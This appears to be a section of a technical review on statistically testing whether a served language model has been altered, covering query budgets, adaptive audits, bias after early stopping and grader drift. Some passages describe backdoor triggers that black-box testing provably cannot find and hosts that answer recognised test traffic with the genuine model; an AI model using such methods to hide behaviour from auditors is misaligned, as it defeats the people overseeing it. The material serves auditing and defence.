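#### Changes that leave a mark

A partial change is much easier to detect if the affected answers contain something the baseline almost never produces. Anthropic's second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company has since added a check for unexpected characters.

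*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the theory for this case. Call an answer a tell if it has the unusual feature, and let q be the share of the other model's answers that are tells. The tester raises an alarm at the first tell. To catch a share s with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to send

m = ln(1/δ) / (s·q)

queries, so halving the share only doubles the cost. If half of the other model's answers are tells and it handles 16% of requests, 38 queries give a 95% chance of detection. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the baseline must produce tells with a probability of at most 0.05/38, or 0.13%. Confirming that takes about 2,300 baseline answers without a single tell, but these come from the trusted model and the tester can reuse them.

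When the two models' answers overlap too much for such a mark to exist, the number of queries needed again grows as 1/s². In experiments with pairs of commercial models, detecting shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries, which fits 1/s scaling. These counts are for reaching an AUC of 0.95, so they don't give power at a fixed alpha. The audit intended for deployment uses a more cautious threshold, and its query count grows as 1/s². With 80 queries and a share of 30%, it had an average power of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That average covers 218 of 272 pairs and excludes the 54 hardest, many of which are closely related models from the same family.

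### A behaviour on one prompt in 10,000

Suppose an update makes the model behave badly on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that m random prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^m. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 prompts, so the tester needs that many for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule as ln(1/η)/p prompts, where p is how often the trigger occurs and η is the acceptable chance of missing it.

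If the baseline never shows the behaviour, a two-sample Fisher's test needs at least six occurrences from the other model to reject at the 5% level. Reaching 80% power then takes about 79,000 answers from each model. If the bad answers are merely toxic, and 10% of the baseline's answers are already toxic, the toxicity rate rises by only 0.009 percentage points, and the test needs about 174 million answers from each model.

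The number of prompts needed depends on the prompt distribution, and a trigger that is rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Someone who hides a trigger on purpose can make this difference in frequency as large as they like, and the model can behave exactly like the baseline on every other prompt.

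Choosing prompts in response to earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava considers a model whose triggers are scattered at random over all possible prompts. Every prompt without a trigger gets the same answer as before, so the tester learns nothing about where to look next. With m queries, the chance of hitting a trigger is at most m·p, however the tester chooses them. He also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could build a model whose trigger no tester can find in a realistic amount of time, although the person with the secret key can produce it. This second result assumes that the tester can't compute the function the model uses to recognise the trigger.

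Real triggers may be easier to find. If the trigger is a topic, date or phrase that the tester suspects, the tester can sample prompts so that it appears in 1% of them, and 300 prompts are then enough.

### Choosing prompts to raise power

The same effect applies to ordinary changes. If an update affects only 1% of prompts, a test that averages over all prompts needs 10,000 times as many answers as one that uses only the affected prompts. Testing with the border inputs described earlier uses this effect for the first token. The tester can find sensitive prompts before the test, using separate answers, or during it. Searching during the test is valid only for some null hypotheses.

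When testing whether two models have the same output distribution on every prompt, the tester may pick each prompt after seeing all the earlier answers. If the distributions are the same, a bet on which model gave which new answer has an expected gain of zero whatever the prompt, so the wealth process keeps its false-positive guarantee.

When the hypothesis is about an average over prompts, the same freedom to choose prompts lets the false-positive rate exceed its bound. The earlier update, for example, raises toxicity from 10% to 15% on half of all prompts and lowers it to 5% on the rest, so the average is unchanged. A tester who notices this and sends only prompts from the half where toxicity rose will reach a wealth of 20 after about 520 pairs on average, and will almost always reject a true hypothesis. The correction for uneven sampling described earlier prevents this.

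*Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) develops a test that chooses which observations to collect as the data come in. It keeps an anytime-valid bound on false positives and aims to use fewer observations than choosing them at random.

### Auditing for a weak spot

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies what an auditor can conclude from a few dozen cases chosen as the audit proceeds. It tests one system against a required score instead of comparing two models. The null hypothesis is that the system reaches the required average score on every group of cases that makes up at least, say, 5% of the total. Because this covers every group the auditor might pick, the auditor can switch between groups at will, as long as the cases within each group are drawn at random.

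Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that a group's true accuracy is 58%. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.42/0.17 = 2.47, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83 = 0.70. If the group's accuracy is 58%, the wealth takes about 17 cases on average to reach 20. If it is 83% or higher, the expected multiplier is at most 1. The system's overall accuracy may still be 88% after a rejection, which shows only that some sufficiently large group is below 83% accuracy.

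An automated auditor was tested on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor was not given the categories. It used earlier results to predict which cases were likely to fail, and it ended up sampling the weak categories most. In a simulation with science questions, an auditor that was told the failing group in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases, and auditors that adapted found more failures than those with a fixed plan. When the simulated system had no weak spot, no method reported one in any of 100 repetitions.

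Certifying that the system has no weak spot is harder. In the authors' framework, the auditor claims that their strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of cases, and the system passes if the data refute that claim. The authors prove that no anytime-valid test of the claim can have power above its false-positive rate before the budget runs out. A weak auditor also passes nearly every system. In simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group.

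A similar design would suit comparing two models. The null hypothesis would be that the modified model is no more toxic than the baseline on any group that makes up at least 5% of prompts. Each round, the tester would choose a group, draw a prompt from it at random and bet that the modified model scores higher for toxicity. A rejection would mean that toxicity has risen in at least one such group, even if average toxicity has fallen.

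### A host that treats tests differently

All these sample sizes assume that the tester receives the same service as everyone else. If a host recognises test traffic and answers it with the genuine model, the tester's data come from the baseline. The null hypothesis is then true for everything the tester can observe, so a valid test rejects with probability at most alpha, however many answers it uses. Prompts that look like ordinary requests make recognition harder but can't rule it out. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users can reliably audit a determined provider. They suggest hardware that certifies which program and weights produced an answer, though the provider must agree to install it. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced tokens generated per second by about 3%.

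## Finding out what changed after a rejection

A rejection from a valid test is evidence that, on the prompts used, the two models' outputs differ by more than the null hypothesis allows. It doesn't show how large the difference is, what caused it or whether it harms anyone.

Outsiders often can't find the cause of a rejection. When Gao and colleagues audited nine companies, only two disclosed optimizations that could alter outputs. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together compressed some models. Ten of the 11 endpoints that failed belonged to companies that had disclosed no such optimizations.

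A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of accuracy. On the programming problems, Perplexity's copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit copy wrote nonsense ending in strings of exclamation marks. The measured distance between them was large, but their accuracy barely differed because both solved under 10% of the problems.

### How large the change is

For a behaviour score, the tester can report a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose 40 of 400 baseline answers are toxic, compared with 64 of 400 from the modified model. The p-value is 0.012, and the estimated rise is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 10.6 points. A developer who would ignore a rise of 2 points can't tell whether this rise is large enough to matter, because the interval includes values below 2.

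That interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. After a betting test, the tester needs a confidence sequence instead. To build one, the tester runs a separate betting game for each possible difference m, using the multiplier 1 + λ(b − b′ − m) and splitting the money between positive and negative stakes. The interval contains every m whose game has never reached a wealth of 20. The game for the true difference has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval contains the true difference at all times with a probability of at least 95%. At the moment of rejection, the game for m = 0 has only just reached 20, so one end of the interval is close to zero. To get a more precise estimate, the tester has to keep collecting answers.

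### Why an early stop exaggerates

The plain average at the moment of stopping is too high, because a test stops early mainly when chance has made the difference look large. In the earlier example of 50% against 40%, with a stake of 0.2, the wealth reaches 20 only when the baseline has won enough more pairs than it has lost. If half the pairs are ties, the estimated difference is then roughly 0.05 + 15/n, where n is the number of pairs so far, compared with a true difference of 0.1.

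| Pairs when the test stops | Estimated difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 235 | 11 points | 10 points |
| 300 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 600 | 7.5 points | 10 points |

More than 60% of runs stop early enough to overstate the change, and the average estimate is about 13 points. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) simulated a test that draws from two sources in turn. The average came out too high for the source hypothesized to be higher and too low for the other, whether or not the sources differed. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that runs that reach a preset limit without rejecting err in the opposite direction.

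Medical trials that stop early because a drug seems to work have the same problem. According to *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, such trials are prone to stop at a "random high", and later trials tend to find smaller effects. *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs, 2017) reports that the bias fades if the first look doesn't come too early and the number of looks is fixed.

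The simplest remedy is to collect a new sample of fixed size after the alarm and estimate the difference from that sample alone. In the example, 1,000 new pairs would give the difference to within about 4 points. If the provider has changed the model again by then, the tester can instead use a statistical correction, such as those in *Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests*.

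### Describing the change and testing the description

After a rejection, someone will read the answers and propose a description of the change, such as "the new model hedges more". If they test that description on the same answers, the bound on false positives no longer holds, because they chose the description to fit those answers.

Statisticians call this double dipping. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the largest of many noisy measurements and computing the usual 90% interval for its true value. When no true value stood out from the rest, the interval contained the true value in under 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. The figure was 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. The error is worst when there is nothing to find, and that is when a tester needs the bound.

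The tester can split the data, proposing descriptions of the change from one part and testing them on the other. Dividing alpha by the number of descriptions instead wouldn't work, because nobody can count the descriptions a reader considered while looking for anything unusual. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) explains that if the choice of descriptions depends only on the first part, an ordinary valid test on the second part keeps its error rate for whatever was chosen. The choice can follow any method, even a hunch, as *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out. All answers to the same prompt must go into the same part, since they resemble one another.

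Splitting the data leaves less for choosing a test and for running it. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses all the data for both steps and adjusts the rejection threshold to account for choosing the test on the same data. This requires a fixed list of candidate tests, so it doesn't suit free-form descriptions of what changed.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how the size of an error pattern can change in a second sample. The study used 80 questions to find the kinds on which a single model makes the most errors, and another 80 to check those patterns. Questions that needed a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 percentage points higher than the others in the first sample, but 48 points higher in the second. Of the six patterns that passed the check, the three largest in the first sample shrank in the second, and the three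 smallest grew.

They then shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. Their method found at least one pattern in 10% to 23% of first halves, depending on the dataset. Checking the patterns on the second half reduced this to 3% to 9%. But the samples were so small that when a question type truly raised the error rate by 15 points, the method confirmed it less than 10% of the time.

Automated searches need the second sample even more. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, asked language models to find behaviour patterns in another model, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model judged its own findings, between 40% and nearly 100% of its claims were false when checked on new queries. Reserving half the queries for a separate test, with an e-value version of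 the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, reduced this to around the 10% target but also cut true discoveries by 36% on average.

### Letting one model propose and another check

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, apply the split to a model and an altered copy of it. Their pipeline works as follows:

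1. Group the prompts by topic and collect answers from both models under the same sampling settings.
2. In each group, set aside some of the prompts, with all their answers, for testing.
3. Show a strong language model about 20 answers from each model to the remaining prompts, and ask it to describe the difference in at most 100 words.
4. Give a cheaper model that description and one set-aside answer at a time, without revealing which model wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer matches the baseline's side of the description.
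5. Test whether the baseline's answers score higher, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to each set of prompts.

The 5% limits the expected share of false descriptions among those that pass. The table shows the average number that passed over three runs, and the column headings give the number proposed.

| Alteration | Statements about personality and values (135) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
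|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B with ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The reasoning-trained model was more likely to stay on topic and to describe itself as an AI without goals of its own. The model with ten edited facts kept drifting into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the edits set a man's home at his death to Tirana, the Albanian capital. This model's results on a standard benchmark based on yes-or-no answers changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. The model trained to forget Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and gave vaguer facts about unrelated people. None of the descriptions that passed on the Wikipedia prompts mentioned Harry Potter.

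Pope and colleagues also tested the pipeline on differences they created by instructing a model to answer as one of 36 personas. The pipeline recovered the persona in every run, even when the prompts were about other subjects. Proposing and checking each description cost about nine cents.

A description that passes lets a grader tell the two models apart, but parts of it may still be false. Most descriptions list several differences, and the grader may be using only one. The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the grader. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 per prompt set passed with the main grader, but only 14 and 17 with two others.

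The result of zero out of 135 in the forgetting experiment is reassuring, but the model had changed, so it isn't a same-model comparison. The 5% limit on false descriptions is also less secure for the misconception questions. Each group has about 54 questions, so one answer per question from each model would give only 108 answers to score. The test used between 120 and 400, so it counted several answers to the same question as independent. For a claim about new questions, the true share of false descriptions could therefore be higher than 5%.

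### When the grader has changed

If a language model does the scoring, an alarm may mean only that the grader has changed. A tester who has kept the old answers can avoid this problem by rescoring them with the current grader. But many monitors compare live scores with a fixed target, so an unannounced update to the grader looks like a change in the product's quality.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a second test to such a monitor. Before it starts, people score 200 fixed items, called anchors. For every five items in the live stream, the current grader scores one randomly chosen anchor again. Let g be the gap between the grader's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q its average before monitoring began. The tester bets on the gap with the multipliers

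1 + λ(q − g) and 1 + λ(g − q),

which make money if the grader has become harsher or more lenient, respectively. With five scoring criteria there are ten such games, so at an alpha of 0.1 each must reach a wealth of 100.

The monitor attributes the change to the grader if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set number of items afterwards. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if only the product has changed, the probability of attributing the change to the grader is at most alpha.

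Li compared the anchor test with two older methods on 60 simulated streams per setting. Each stream was 1,200 items long, and any change came after item 300. In each cell, the first figure is for assistants' answers and the second is for summaries.

| Method | False alarms | Detected: newer, more lenient grader | Detected: stricter grading prompt | Detected: artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
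| Anchor test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling test at 5%, repeated without correction | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley detector, threshold set on unchanged streams | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The rolling test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, raised an alarm in every stream with a change. It scores below 100% only because 16 of the 60 alarms for assistants' answers, and 10 for summaries, came before the change. The anchor test's 3% is two streams in 60, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, the alpha that Li chose.

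Identifying which component changed is harder than detecting a change. A harsher grader also lowers the scores in the main test, so the monitor has to detect the change in the anchor scores before the main test detects it. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 streams of assistants' answers in which the grader had become harsher. With 200 anchors, one rescoring for every five items and a window of 50 items, it never made this error. In a more realistic test, which used the stricter grading prompt, it made the error in 29 of 120 streams with a window of 50 items and in 10 with a window of 300.

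When both the grader and the product have changed, the rule identifies only the grader. It can also miss a grader that has changed on just one topic, because the anchors are pooled. The experiments replayed stored scores, so an unchanged grader gave exactly the same score every time and q was exact. In live use, a grader's scores vary slightly, so q is an estimate, and a monitor that runs for long enough will start to win bets on the error in that estimate even if the grader hasn't changed. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

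### Checking a claimed false-positive rate

Someone who reads that a test "keeps false positives below 5%" can ask these questions about it:

1. Which null hypothesis does the 5% refer to, and on which prompts? The figure may cover only part of the system. Li's 3% is the rate for the anchor test. The main test has its own alpha of 0.1, so the guarantee for the whole monitor is a false-alarm rate of at most 20%.
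2. What is the unit of independence? For a claim about new prompts, it should be the prompt, not the single answer.
3. What is the stopping rule? The tester should have fixed the sample size in advance or used an anytime-valid test. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting medical trials, asks authors to say why a trial stopped early and who decided to stop it. The same two facts belong in a report on a model.
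4. Which outputs suggested the hypothesis, the prompts and the score? They must not be the ones used in the test.
5. How many same-model runs were there, how many raised an alarm, and did the two samples in each run differ in host, date and grader as the real samples did?
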